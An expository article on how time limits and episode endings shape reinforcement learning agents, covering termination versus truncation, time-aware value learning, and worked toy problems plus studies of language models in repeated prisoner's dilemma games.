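# How time limits and episode ends change what reinforcement learning agents do

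## Episodes, time limits and the two meanings of an ending

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent's *environment* is everything it acts on. At each discrete time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. For a simulated walking robot, the state might list the angles and speeds of the joints, the action might set the force at each joint, and the reward might grow with the distance covered. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

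An agent usually trains in *episodes*, runs that each begin in some starting state and later stop, after which a new one begins. Some episodes stop because something happens in them, such as a robot falling over or reaching a door. Many stop only because they reach a *time limit*, a number of steps T that the engineer sets and after which the environment resets. The limit can change which action is best, and it can also make the agent learn wrong estimates of what its actions are worth. Which of these happens depends on whether the limit is part of the task.

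### What the agent adds up

The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of the rewards from the present step on. In a task without an end, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the coming step, r₂ the reward for the step after it, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward by one more factor for every step of delay. As long as γ is below 1 and the rewards stay within bounds, the endless sum comes to a finite number. In a task that stops at step T, an agent at step t has n = T − t steps left, and the sum breaks off:

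G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

A sum of finitely many rewards stays finite without discounting. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the discount factor γ can then equal 1, though practitioners commonly keep it lower to favour early rewards.

With discounting, the two formulas give nearly the same return when the time limit is distant, but they can differ greatly when it is near. Suppose that every step gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99. The return without a limit is 100. With a limit 1,000 steps away it is still almost exactly 100, but with a limit ten steps away it is only about 9.6. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019) shows more generally that if no reward exceeds R in size and n steps remain, the expected returns with and without the cut-off differ by at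 most γⁿR/(1 − γ), which shrinks as n grows.

A time limit can also change which action is best. In *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) use a toy problem with three opening moves. The moves lead to 2, 10 and 11 points per step, with a longer wait for each larger reward. An agent with five steps left should choose the 2-point move, which earns 6 points in total, because the other two would earn nothing in time. With no end and γ = 0.9, the three moves are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the 10-point move is best.

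### Learning a forecast from a forecast

Most algorithms in this field estimate the value of a state, or of taking a particular action there, rather than work with returns directly. The *value* of a state, v(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state on. One way to estimate it is to play episodes to the end and average the returns that followed each visit to the state, which is called a Monte Carlo method.

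The other way is *bootstrapping*. The algorithm waits for a single step, sees the reward r and the next state s′, and uses its own current estimate for s′ in place of the rewards still to come. The target for the update is

y = r + γv(s′)

and the algorithm moves its old estimate for s part of the way towards y. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and v(s′) = 50, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If the old estimate for s was 40 and the algorithm closes a tenth of the gap, the new estimate is 41.05. Over many steps, information about rewards travels backwards in this way from each state to the states that lead to it.

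When an episode stops at s′, the algorithm must assign a value to v(s′). If nothing can follow s′, that value should be zero, so the target is y = r, which is 1 in the example. If the episode stopped for the engineer's convenience, rewards would have continued, so 50.5 is the better target even though the agent did exactly the same things.

### Termination and truncation

A *termination* is an ending that is part of the task, such as checkmate in chess, a robot reaching its goal, or a car crashing. A *truncation* is imposed from outside the task and cuts off an episode that would otherwise have continued.

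A time limit can cause either a termination or a truncation. A football match lasts a set time, and goals after the final whistle do not count, so a team with a one-goal lead has good reason to play differently with two minutes left than at half-time. This is a *time-limited task*, whose aim is the best return within the limit. The end of the match is a termination, even though only the clock caused it. A robot that should learn to walk for as long as its owner likes has a *time-unlimited task*. If its trainers put it back at the start every 1,000 steps, the reset is a truncation, because step 1,000 has no significance for walking.

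The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, a widely used collection of training environments, makes the same distinction and counts a time limit built into the task as termination. It also gives an example of truncation that doesn't involve a time limit, in which the episode ends because a robot has crossed a boundary that exists only for physical reasons and is not part of the task.

Truncating episodes is useful because frequent resets put the agent into many different situations. Pardo and colleagues note that varied starting states can keep it from settling on a policy that only works in one part of the environment. Truncation does harm when the learning algorithm treats the reset as a true ending, with no rewards possible after it. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the result as a bias in the value estimates, which leave out the rewards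 beyond the cut. It lets training episodes run past the nominal limit until the discounted sum of the missing rewards must be small. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, some 460 extra steps bring that sum below 1, against a full return of up to 100. The method takes extra simulation time and works only if the episode can continue past the limit.

An algorithm cannot determine from the rewards alone which kind of ending has occurred. A reset after 1,000 steps produces the same data whether the designer wants a robot to walk as far as possible in 1,000 steps or to keep walking indefinitely. The designer has to decide which goal applies and pass that decision on to the learning algorithm.

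### Solving the last step first

For time-limited tasks there is an old exact method, *backward induction*, which applies whenever one knows how the environment responds to each action. One begins at the end. With no steps left, every state is worth zero (or some fixed final payment). With one step left, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. With two steps left, it is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and the one-step value just computed, and so on back to the start:

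v₀(s) = 0

vₙ(s) = the highest expected r + γvₙ₋₁(s′) that any action offers

In *Finite Horizon Q-learning*, VP and Bhatnagar (2022) write the procedure for costs instead of rewards and prove that it yields an optimal policy, which consists of one rule for each step. They observe that a single rule for all steps is rarely optimal when the horizon is finite.

A made-up example shows why. A worker has a blunt saw that cuts 3 planks per step. Sharpening it takes one step, in which the worker cuts nothing, and the saw then cuts 5 planks per step for good. Planks count equally whenever the worker cuts them (γ = 1). Starting from the last step and working upwards in time gives these totals for a worker who holds a blunt saw:

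| Steps left | Cut now, then do the best | Sharpen now, then cut | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | cut |
| 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 5 | cut |
| 3 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 10 | sharpen |
| 4 | 3 + 10 = 13 | 15 | sharpen |

Each row uses the best total from the row above it. The saw is equally blunt in all four rows, but the right action changes when the number of steps left falls from three to two, because too few steps then remain to make up for one used on sharpening.

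Kaelbling and colleagues distinguish this countdown from *receding-horizon control*, in which the agent always plans as though h steps remained. A worker who always planned three steps ahead would sharpen a blunt saw at any time of day, including the last minute. Such an agent is short-sighted, but its policy does not change as closing time approaches. The shift in the table requires an agent whose horizon shrinks.

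### A state without the clock

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that each state has the *Markov property*, which means that it includes everything about the past that affects the future. A rolling ball's position lacks this property because its next position also depends on its speed, so the state must include both.

In a time-limited task, a state that omits the remaining time fails this test. "Blunt saw" does not determine the return still available, which ranges from 3 to 15 planks in the table. Pardo and colleagues picture the true environment as a stack of T copies of the visible one, with the end of the episode below the last copy. Every action moves the agent down one level. An agent without a clock cannot tell the levels apart, so situations that differ only in the time left look identical to it, a problem called *state aliasing*.

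Aliasing does damage in two ways. The more obvious is that the agent cannot follow the best policy, because it must apply the same rule whenever it gets the same input. Suppose the worker has no watch and picks up the blunt saw with one, two, three or four steps left, each equally often. Always cutting yields 7.5 planks on average, and so does always sharpening first. The policy in the table yields 8.5, but it requires a watch.

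The second kind of damage is to the value estimates, and through them to learning. When the worker cuts with the blunt saw on the last step, the bootstrapped target is 3. On any earlier step, the target for the same action in the same state is 3 plus the estimated value of still having a blunt saw. The algorithm stores one value for both cases, so it learns an average that is wrong for each. The correct values are 3 with one step left and 15 with four, so even the best compromise, 9, is 6 too high in the first case and 6 too low in the second.

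To an agent that can't observe how much time has passed, the time limit looks like random termination. Pardo and colleagues add that the apparent probability of termination depends on the agent's own behavior. If the agent stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps, the episode ends on one of its T visits to that state. If it learns to leave that state at once, the episode never ends there. The environment therefore appears to change its rules whenever the policy changes, which makes training unstable as well as inaccurate.

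The problem also arises within episodes. In *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) study agents with two layers, in which an upper policy sets a new subgoal every few steps and a lower policy pursues it. A subgoal's value depends on how many steps remain before the upper policy chooses again, so they learn a separate value for each number of remaining steps. They write that without this distinction, the same input can receive incompatible targets.

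### An old result that went missing

Mathematicians already knew this. Dynamic programming and optimal control, the older fields from which reinforcement learning took much of its theory, had long treated the remaining time as part of a finite-horizon problem. Kaelbling and colleagues noted in their 1996 survey that an agent's policy may change as its remaining lifetime gets shorter, and that a system with a hard deadline calls for a finite-horizon model. They also explained that the field mostly used the infinite-horizon discounted return instead because it is easier to handle mathematically and allows one policy to serve at every step.

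Harada (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, brought the finite horizon into reinforcement learning proper. Harada accepted that adding the time to the state and running a standard algorithm as if the task had no end works, but showed that it wastes existing knowledge of the problem's structure. In the saw example, a worker who has once seen that a blunt saw cuts 3 planks knows it for every row of the table, whereas an algorithm that treats "blunt, two steps left" and "blunt, three steps left" as unrelated states has to learn it separately for each. Pardo and colleagues credit Harada with the first demonstration in this literature that time matters in time-limited problems, but they still chose to add the time to the state. They wanted to cover tasks in which the rewards and the environment's responses also vary with time, so an observation at one moment need not hold at another.

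In 2018 Pardo and colleagues found that researchers had largely overlooked Harada's point, both in their algorithms and in the popular benchmarks. The standard simulated robot tasks of the time had a preset limit, typically 1,000 steps. The agent wasn't told how much time was left, and the software reported a timeout as though the robot had fallen. This set-up suits neither time-limited tasks, where the agent needs to know the time left, nor time-unlimited tasks, where it must account for rewards after the cutoff.

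Agents trained in this way often did reasonably well anyway, which may be why few people noticed the problem. Pardo and colleagues suggest that the limit may be so long that agents hardly ever reach it. The observations may also roughly indicate the time, as when a robot's distance from the start grows during the episode. The agent may seldom meet the same state at different times, or a low discount factor may reduce the conflict. Some of these reasons stop applying as the agent improves, since a robot that no longer falls over reaches the time limit in every episode.

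For time-limited tasks, Pardo and colleagues propose including the remaining time in the agent's input, which makes the agent *time-aware*. For time-unlimited tasks, they propose that when the limit cuts an episode short, the algorithm should still use the estimated value of the last state reached, a method they call *partial-episode bootstrapping*.

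## Two small problems in which the last steps invite risk

A shortage of time made the worker with the blunt saw stop investing, but not take risks. Pardo and colleagues built two other small problems in which an agent has reason to do something in the last steps that would be foolish with more time left. In the Last Moment problem, the agent takes a reward whose penalties all come after the episode ends. In the Queue of Cars, a driver risks a collision to reach an exit in time. Both agents seem to turn reckless as the limit approaches, but for different reasons, so a fix for one may not work for the other.

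### The Last Moment problem

The problem has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A and at each step either stays there, for a reward of 0, or jumps to B, for a reward of 1. The only action in B gives a reward of -1 and keeps the agent there. The episode ends after T steps.

Suppose the agent jumps with n steps left, counting the jump itself. It collects 1 point and then pays 1 on each of the remaining n − 1 steps, so its undiscounted return is

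1 − (n − 1) = 2 − n

A jump on the last step is worth 1, a jump one step earlier is worth 0, and a jump at the start of a 100-step episode is worth −98. Backward induction gives the best plan. With one step left, jumping is worth 1 and staying is worth 0, so the agent should jump. With two steps left, jumping is worth 0, but staying is worth 1 because the agent can jump on the next step. By the same reasoning, staying is better at every earlier step, so the agent should stay for T − 1 steps and then jump, for a return of 1. It cannot do better, because it can collect the reward for jumping only once.

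Discounting hardly changes this. With two steps left, jumping immediately is worth 1 − γ and waiting is worth γ, so waiting is better whenever γ is above 0.5.

State B is as bad on the last step as on the first. If the simulation continued for 1,000 steps after the jump, the agent would lose 1,000 points, but its return doesn't include that loss.

### The same problem without a clock

A time-unaware agent receives the same input, "A", at every step until it jumps, so its policy is just the probability p of jumping. Pardo and colleagues first wrote that for any T above 1, the best such an agent can do is stay in place, for a return of 0.

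That holds if the agent must always stay or always jump, but an agent that chooses at random, jumping with probability p at each step, can do better when T = 2. If it jumps on the first step, it ends with 1 − 1 = 0, and if it never jumps, it earns 0. It earns 1 if it stays once and then jumps on the last step, which happens with probability (1 − p)p. The expected return is therefore p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25.

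With three steps, mistimed jumps become expensive. A jump on the first step is worth −1, on the second 0 and on the third 1, so the expected return is

−p + p(1 − p)² = −p²(2 − p)

This is negative for every p above 0, and staying is best. Longer limits make an early jump worse still. A revised version of the paper has the corrected claim: there, Pardo and colleagues give jumping half the time as the best policy for T = 2 and never jumping for T above 2. (Strictly, the second part needs γ = 1. With γ = 0.99 and three steps, the best policy is to jump about once in 200 steps, which earns some 0.00005 points.)

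The agent needs some notion of the remaining time to learn the best policy for this problem, whatever learning method it uses. Pardo and colleagues point out that this is true even of Monte Carlo methods, which don't use bootstrapping. If T never varies, the agent only needs to count its steps.

### Endings that come at random

Like hiding the clock, removing the fixed last step can stop the last-step jump. Suppose the episode has a 1% chance of stopping after every step. An agent that jumps earns 1 and can then expect to spend 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 99 steps in the trap, so the jump is worth 1 − 99 = −98. Knowing the time doesn't help the agent, because the jump has the same value at every step: an episode that has already lasted 500 steps is expected to continue for as long as a new one.

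A discount factor of 0.99 produces the same numbers in a task without an end. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) explain the link in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. An agent collects a future reward only if the episode is still running when the reward arrives, so the reward's expected value is its size times the chance that the episode lasts that long. If the episode continues after each step with probability γ, the chance that it lasts t more steps is γᵗ, which is also the weight that ordinary discounting gives a reward t steps away. One can therefore read the discount factor as the chance that the episode continues after each step. If an algorithm discounts by 0.99 and the episode also has a 1% chance of stopping after each step, each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by about 0.98.

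The link holds for any distribution of episode lengths. In *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023) study episodes of random length, such as visits to a website. The expected total reward then equals a sum over an endless episode in which the reward at step h is weighted by the chance that an episode lasts at least h steps. If the chance of stopping is the same at every step, these weights shrink by a constant factor. With other distributions they don't, and the best policy may again depend on how much time has passed.

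A random ending does not always remove the incentive to jump. Suppose the computer draws the length of each episode evenly from 1 to 100, and the agent counts its steps. If the agent reaches step 100, it knows the episode is ending and jumps. It gets that far in only one episode in 100 on average, so the expected gain from this plan falls from 1 point to 0.01. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes the general point using the *hazard rate*, the risk of stopping at a given moment. The paper notes that with any discount function other than the exponential, the hazard rate varies over time and preferences among options may change.

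Planning for the average episode length is also a mistake. Episodes with a 1% chance of stopping at each step last 100 steps on average. An agent that treated 100 as a fixed limit would jump at step 100, which more than a third of episodes reach, and then spend an average of 99 steps in the trap. Mandal and colleagues warn against this shortcut for another reason, which is that it fails when a few episodes are extremely long.

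The stopping chance must also be low. If it is q, the agent can expect (1 − q)/q steps in the trap, so a jump is worth:

| Chance of stopping after each step | Expected steps in the trap | Value of jumping |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | −98 |
| 10% | 9 | −8 |
| 25% | 3 | −2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 0.67 |

If the chance of stopping at each step is above 50%, the agent should jump immediately. It never knows which step is the last, but most of the penalty still falls after the episode ends. A high chance of random stopping makes an agent short-sighted throughout the episode, while a fixed time limit makes it short-sighted only near the end.

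### Known and random endings in repeated games

Experimenters have used random endings for years to study cooperation. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In one version, each player earns 65 points if both cooperate and 35 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 100 and the other player 10. Suppose a player's partner cooperates until the player defects, then always defects. Defecting gains the player 35 points in that round but loses 30 in each later round, so, like the jump to B, it is worthwhile when no later rounds remain.

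With two players, the effect of a known last round can spread to earlier rounds. If both will defect in round ten whatever happens, the threat of punishment can't deter defection in round nine, so both should defect then too, and so on back to the first round. This doesn't happen in the Last Moment problem, because nobody in it responds to the agent's plans.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reproduces the results of a 2005 experiment in which people played this version either for a known number of rounds or with a known chance of another round. The expected number of rounds was the same for both groups. When it was two, people cooperated in 27.41% of their choices under the random ending and 10.11% under the fixed one. When it was four, the rates were 37.64% and 21.43%. In single-round games, where the two conditions are the same, they were 9.17% and 10.34%. The gap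 in the longer games therefore comes from uncertainty about the end, not the amount of play. Zheng and colleagues also ran the same design on six language models, which cooperated more when further rounds were possible but responded less flexibly than people to changes in the game.

The stopping chance also matters here. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) pitted models from Google and OpenAI against other strategies in tournaments with stopping chances of 10%, 25% and 75% per round. The paper describes Google's Gemini as growing more ruthless as the future shortened. After a round in which Gemini had cooperated and its opponent had defected, its probability of cooperating again fell from 3.4% at a 10% stopping chance to 1.7% at 25%. At 75%, it defected unconditionally. OpenAI's model instead became more forgiving when the stopping chance rose from 10% to 25%. A particular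 model may therefore not act on an incentive to exploit a short future.

Language models also differ in how they respond to a known last round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 language models play ten-round games whose prompt gave the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and still more than 54% in the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time even in the tenth, compared with 10 to 20% typically for people. Affonso says the Claude models may value cooperation or may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end. The models all read about the ending in a prompt, so the results show how they respond to a described deadline and are no evidence that time limits in training produced the behaviour.

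Researchers who want long games without a known last round can combine the two kinds of ending. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses games that last at least 200 rounds and then have a 75% chance of continuing after each round. Under this rule, an agent in the Last Moment problem would have no good moment to jump, because even after round 200 it could expect three more steps in the trap.

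### The Queue of Cars

Unlike the Last Moment problem, where every consequence is certain, the Queue of Cars involves chance. A driver is behind a slow line of cars, nine slots from an exit. At each step, the *safe* action is to stay in the queue, which has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one slot. The *dangerous* action is to overtake, which has an 80% chance of moving the car forward, a 10% chance of causing a collision that ends the episode, and a 10% chance of leaving the car where it is. The reward is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else.

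Without discounting, the value of a position is the probability of reaching the exit in time. Write W(d, n) for the best achievable probability with d slots to go and n steps left. A driver at the exit has succeeded, so W(0, n) = 1, and one who runs out of time elsewhere has failed, so W(d, 0) = 0. The two actions are worth

safe: 0.5 W(d − 1, n − 1) + 0.5 W(d, n − 1)

dangerous: 0.8 W(d − 1, n − 1) + 0.1 W(d, n − 1)

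One slot from the exit with one step left, these come to 0.50 and 0.80, so the driver should overtake. With two steps left, the safe action succeeds at once half the time and otherwise leaves one more try at 0.80, which makes 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.90. Overtaking gives 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.88. A single extra step is enough to make patience the better choice. The same calculation for longer distances gives:

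| Slots to the exit | Steps left | Safe | Dangerous | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | dangerous |
| 1 | 2 | 0.900 | 0.880 | safe |
| 2 | 2 | 0.400 | 0.640 | dangerous |
| 2 | 3 | 0.770 | 0.784 | dangerous |
| 2 | 4 | 0.867 | 0.838 | safe |
| 3 | 4 | 0.648 | 0.678 | dangerous |
| 3 | 5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | safe |

Subtracting one formula from the other shows that overtaking is better when the driver's chance after a step without progress is less than three quarters of the chance one slot further on. At the start of the queue, nine slots out, the driver does better to overtake with 12 steps left and to wait with 13. If too few steps remain to reach the exit, both actions are worth 0, and a driver who faced any penalty for moving would do best to stop trying.

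An agent can also learn such values from experience, keeping a separate table for each number of steps left. *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Reinke, 2020) describes an algorithm that does this and, in line with Harada's point about wasted knowledge, updates every table from each observed move. Reinke's example is choosing a restaurant, where somebody with little time for lunch should settle for a worse place nearby. In a test on a small grid, the algorithm adapted at once to new time restrictions after its initial training. Ordinary Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for every action in every state, needed about 3,000 episodes to adapt to each one. Reinke's agent picks one policy at the start of an episode and keeps it, but a driver in the queue would have to move down one table at every step, since the right moment to overtake depends on the countdown.

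### What the trained drivers learned

Pardo and colleagues trained drivers with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small, limited steps. One version received the remaining time as an input and the other did not, and neither discounted its rewards. The time-aware driver learned to adjust its overtaking to the time left and the distance to the exit. None of the five time-unaware drivers shown in the paper adapted. They settled on different fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves along the queue, depending on the random numbers used to start training.

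A driver without a clock cannot know whether it has been lucky and advanced quickly, in which case it could wait for the rest of the way, or has stalled for several steps and needs to overtake.

Hiding the clock can make the driver less safe, although it makes the agent in the Last Moment problem safer when T is above 2. Take a driver one slot from the exit who has one, two, three or four steps left, each equally often. With a clock, the best policy is to wait and overtake only on the last step, when the driver has no later chance to reach the exit. This driver reaches the exit 90.6% of the time and crashes 4.7% of the time. Without a clock, always waiting succeeds 76.6% of the time and always overtaking 86.4%, so a driver that maximizes its chance of arriving will always overtake. It then crashes 10.8% of the time, more than twice as often as the driver with a clock.

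When an episode ends at random, with the same chance of stopping at every slot, there is no countdown to respond to, and the same action is best at every slot. The driver should always wait if the stopping chance is below one in seven and always overtake if it is above. At 1%, then, the driver should wait. At 25%, the driver should overtake from the first slot, although jumping into the trap in the Last Moment problem would still be a bad idea.

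### Risk without a taste for it

Pardo and colleagues write that an agent near its time limit may learn riskier actions "leading to higher expected returns". The agent takes a risk only when doing so raises its expected return. Unlike a gambler who enjoys risk, the time-aware driver doesn't overtake when waiting offers better odds. One slot from the exit with two steps left, it waits, because waiting gives it a 0.90 chance of reaching the exit and overtaking gives it 0.88. If it is still there a step later, it overtakes despite the 10% risk of a crash, because its chance is now 0.80 if it overtakes and 0.50 if it waits.

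Being cautious would not change the driver's choice either. The reward is always 1 or 0, so anyone who prefers 1 should pick the action more likely to earn it. A crash earns 0, the same as missing the exit by one slot.

If the driver crashes, it loses only its chance of arriving later. When it is one slot from the exit with two steps left, that chance is 0.80, so it has good reason to avoid a crash. With one step left, the chance is 0, so the driver loses nothing by crashing, even though its attitude to risk is unchanged.

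The obvious fix is to subtract c points for each crash. One slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking is then worth 0.8 − 0.1c and waiting is worth 0.5, so the two are equal at c = 3. A penalty of 3 is enough to remove the advantage of overtaking anywhere in the queue. Overtaking adds 0.3 to the chance of advancing, and advancing is worth at most 1, so a 10% chance of losing 3 points always cancels the gain. However, a driver who always waits misses the exit more often. Starting nine slots out with 12 steps left, that driver arrives 7% of the time, compared with 40% under the best policy without a penalty.

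Whether 3 is the right figure depends on how bad a collision is compared with being late. If a crash really is twice as bad as an arrival is good, the driver is right to overtake on the last step even when the reward counts all the damage, so deadlines do sometimes justify risks. The original problem is flawed because its reward leaves out the damage, and making the reward less abrupt would not fix that. If the driver earned 1 point for each slot gained, a driver six or more slots from the exit should still overtake on each of the last five steps, because a crash so late would forfeit few points.

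An agent can defect in the last round of a repeated game without being willing to take risks, because defecting gives a higher payoff in that round whatever the other player does. Affonso measured risk-taking in other games and found it low in 20 of the 25 models.

In the Last Moment problem, the agent's last step is a choice between a certain 1 for jumping and a certain 0 for not jumping, so even an extremely risk-averse agent would jump. A collision happens within the episode, where a designer can observe and penalize it, but here the episode ends right after the jump, before the trap does any damage. A penalty of more than 1 point on the jump would prevent it, but the designer would have to know what state B leads to in order to know that the penalty was needed.

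## The Two-Goal Gridworld: wrong values when the clock is hidden

In the Last Moment problem and the Queue of Cars, no agent without a clock could follow the best policy. Pardo and colleagues also built a small problem, the Two-Goal Gridworld, in which such an agent could follow the best policy but doesn't learn it. It learns wrong value estimates during training, and it heads for goals it can't reach in time.

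### The set-up

The agent moves around a grid. Reaching the top-right corner earns 50 points and reaching the bottom-left corner earns 20. Each move up, down, left or right subtracts 1 point, and staying put subtracts nothing. An episode starts with the agent in a random cell other than the two goals, and ends when the agent reaches a goal or after three steps.

Pardo and colleagues trained the agent with tabular Q-learning, which stores value estimates in a table, and used a discount factor of 0.99. The agent acted at random throughout training. Once the estimates had settled, its policy was to take the action with the highest estimate in each cell.

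The best policy is to go to a goal if one is within three moves and otherwise to stay put, since moving would only lose points. This policy doesn't require a clock, because every episode starts with three steps left and an agent that follows the policy is never three moves from a goal with only two steps left.

### How value leaks to cells that are too far away

A cell next to the 50-point goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49, however much time is left. For a cell further away, the update target depends on the time left. If the agent moves towards the goal with two or three steps left, the episode continues and the target is −1 + γv′, where v′ is the estimated value of the next cell. If it makes the same move with one step left, the episode ends and the target is −1. An agent without a clock uses the same table entry for all three step counts.

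Since both the starting cells and the actions are random, the three cases are about equally common. The next cell's value therefore enters two updates out of three, and the estimate settles at the average:

v = 2/3(−1 + γv′) + 1/3(−1)

(The fraction is approximate. Some episodes reach a goal before their third step, so cells near a goal get slightly fewer last-step updates.)

With γ = 0.99, the formula simplifies to v = −1 + 0.66v′. Starting from 49, it gives 31.3 for a cell two moves from the goal, 19.7 for three moves and 12.0 for four. The table compares these estimates with the correct values for an agent that waits when it has too little time, leaving the 20-point goal aside:

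| Moves to the 50-point goal | Estimate without a clock | Correct, 3 steps left | Correct, 2 steps left | Correct, 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent is four moves from the goal and can never get there in three steps. Its estimate for that cell is still 12.0, because the update uses the estimate of 19.7 for the next cell, three moves from the goal. The 19.7 is high because an agent that starts there can reach the goal, but one that arrives from further back has at most two steps left, which is too few. The algorithm uses the same estimate in both cases, so an agent that starts four moves away makes three moves towards the goal, ends one cell short and loses 3 points.

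The formula is positive up to seven moves from the goal, where its value is 1.4, and just below zero at eight. So in a large enough grid, the agent would head for the goal from more than twice the distance it can cover.

A larger reward could even lead the agent away from a goal it could reach. Suppose the far goal paid 100 points and the agent stood four moves from it and two from the 20-point goal. The next cell towards the far goal would have an estimated value of 41.5, against 19 for the next cell towards the near one. The agent would therefore head for the 100 points, even though the episode would end before it got there.

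### A visible deadline can make an agent idle

The time-aware agent has a separate table for each number of steps left. It bases its estimate for the fourth cell with three steps left on the value of the third cell with two steps left, which is correctly 0. The high value of the third cell with three steps left is in another table, so it doesn't affect this estimate. Pardo and colleagues report that this agent easily learns the best policy, which is to head for the nearest goal when there is enough time and otherwise stay in place.

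In the two earlier problems, seeing the clock made the agents take a trapped reward or risk a collision at the last moment. Here it makes the agent stay still when too little time remains to reach a goal. In all three problems, the agent ignores what would happen after the limit. Here that is only a reward, so the agent has no reason to keep taking the penalty for moving.

Whether waiting is correct depends on the task. If the three-step limit is real, the idle agent saves points. If the designer added the limit only to restart training often, the agent should head for the 50-point goal from every cell. An engineer who saw the time-aware agent standing still might think training had failed, even though the agent had learned the best policy for its reward and time limit.

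Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, also learn a separate estimate for each number of future steps, to show people when an agent expects its rewards. They prove that the estimates converge to the correct values when the algorithm uses tables and tries every action in every state often enough. In one of their examples, a simulated taxi can see its fuel level, which works much like a clock. With 10 units of fuel, it plans to pick up its passenger and drive straight to the destination, but with 9 it plans to refuel first. One drawback of separate tables is that each one learns from the table for one fewer step. All the tables start at zero, and Ruggeri and colleagues found that the remaining errors were mostly underestimates.

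### A chance of stopping that depends on the policy

The two-thirds in the formula depends on how the agent behaves. Suppose an agent without a clock already follows the best policy and only occasionally tries something else. It then enters the cell two moves from the goal with two or three steps left, and almost never with one. Timeouts in that cell become very rare, and its estimate rises from 31.3 to 47.5. The estimate for the third cell rises from 19.7 to 46.0. These cells now look safer to the agent, although the grid hasn't changed.

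The agent still waits in the fourth cell, so when it tries a move from there, it may have three, two or one steps left. Two of those three updates now bootstrap from 46.0 instead of 19.7, so the estimated value of moving rises from 12.0 to 29.4. The correct policy has made the wrong action look better, and the agent soon starts leaving the fourth cell. It then passes through the nearer cells with too little time left, so timeouts become common there again and the estimates for those cells fall. The agent doesn't go back to waiting, because its estimate for moving is still higher than its estimate for staying put.

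Pardo and colleagues' agent acted at random throughout training, so these proportions stayed constant and the values in its table could converge. Many algorithms learn from the behaviour of a policy that keeps changing. In *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025) study a form of Q-learning in which the agent's input leaves out part of the true state. They prove that it converges under mild conditions, but to values that depend on how often the policy that collects the data visits each situation. Stored experience therefore goes out of date as the policy changes, which causes problems for algorithms that reuse it.

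Changes in episode length can also distort the size of policy updates. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) considers tasks that end when the agent reaches a target, so a better policy may finish sooner. It shows that one common formula for the policy update should include the expected episode length, which people often leave out because they assume it is constant. If episodes shorten from 500 steps to 50 during training, leaving it out makes the later updates ten times larger relative to the correct ones. Including it significantly improved performance in most of the paper's experiments.

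Training data can also shift for a simpler reason, which is that episodes reset at the same time. Researchers training robots often run thousands of copies of a simulation at once and update the policy after a few steps. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) point out in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that if all the copies start together, one update uses only the beginnings of episodes and a later one only the ends. They start the copies at different points instead, and report faster learning and better final performance on difficult robot tasks. Synchronized resets can affect agents with a clock as well. For an agent without a clock, they would also bunch the timeouts into a few updates.

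### Complete returns and longer lookahead

Monte Carlo methods don't have this problem because they never use one cell's estimate to compute another's. An agent that starts in the fourth cell collects only penalties, so its average return is negative.

Between Monte Carlo and ordinary bootstrapping are methods that count the actual rewards for several steps before they use an estimate. The next table applies these options to an agent that always heads for the 50-point goal and is equally likely to have one, two or three steps left:

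| Moves to the 50-point goal | Estimate after one step | Estimate after two steps | Complete returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 8.6 | −2.0 |

Two moves from the goal, all the methods give the same estimate, so it is a fair average of different situations. One-step bootstrapping starts to overestimate the value at three moves. At four moves, only complete returns give a negative estimate, which favours waiting.

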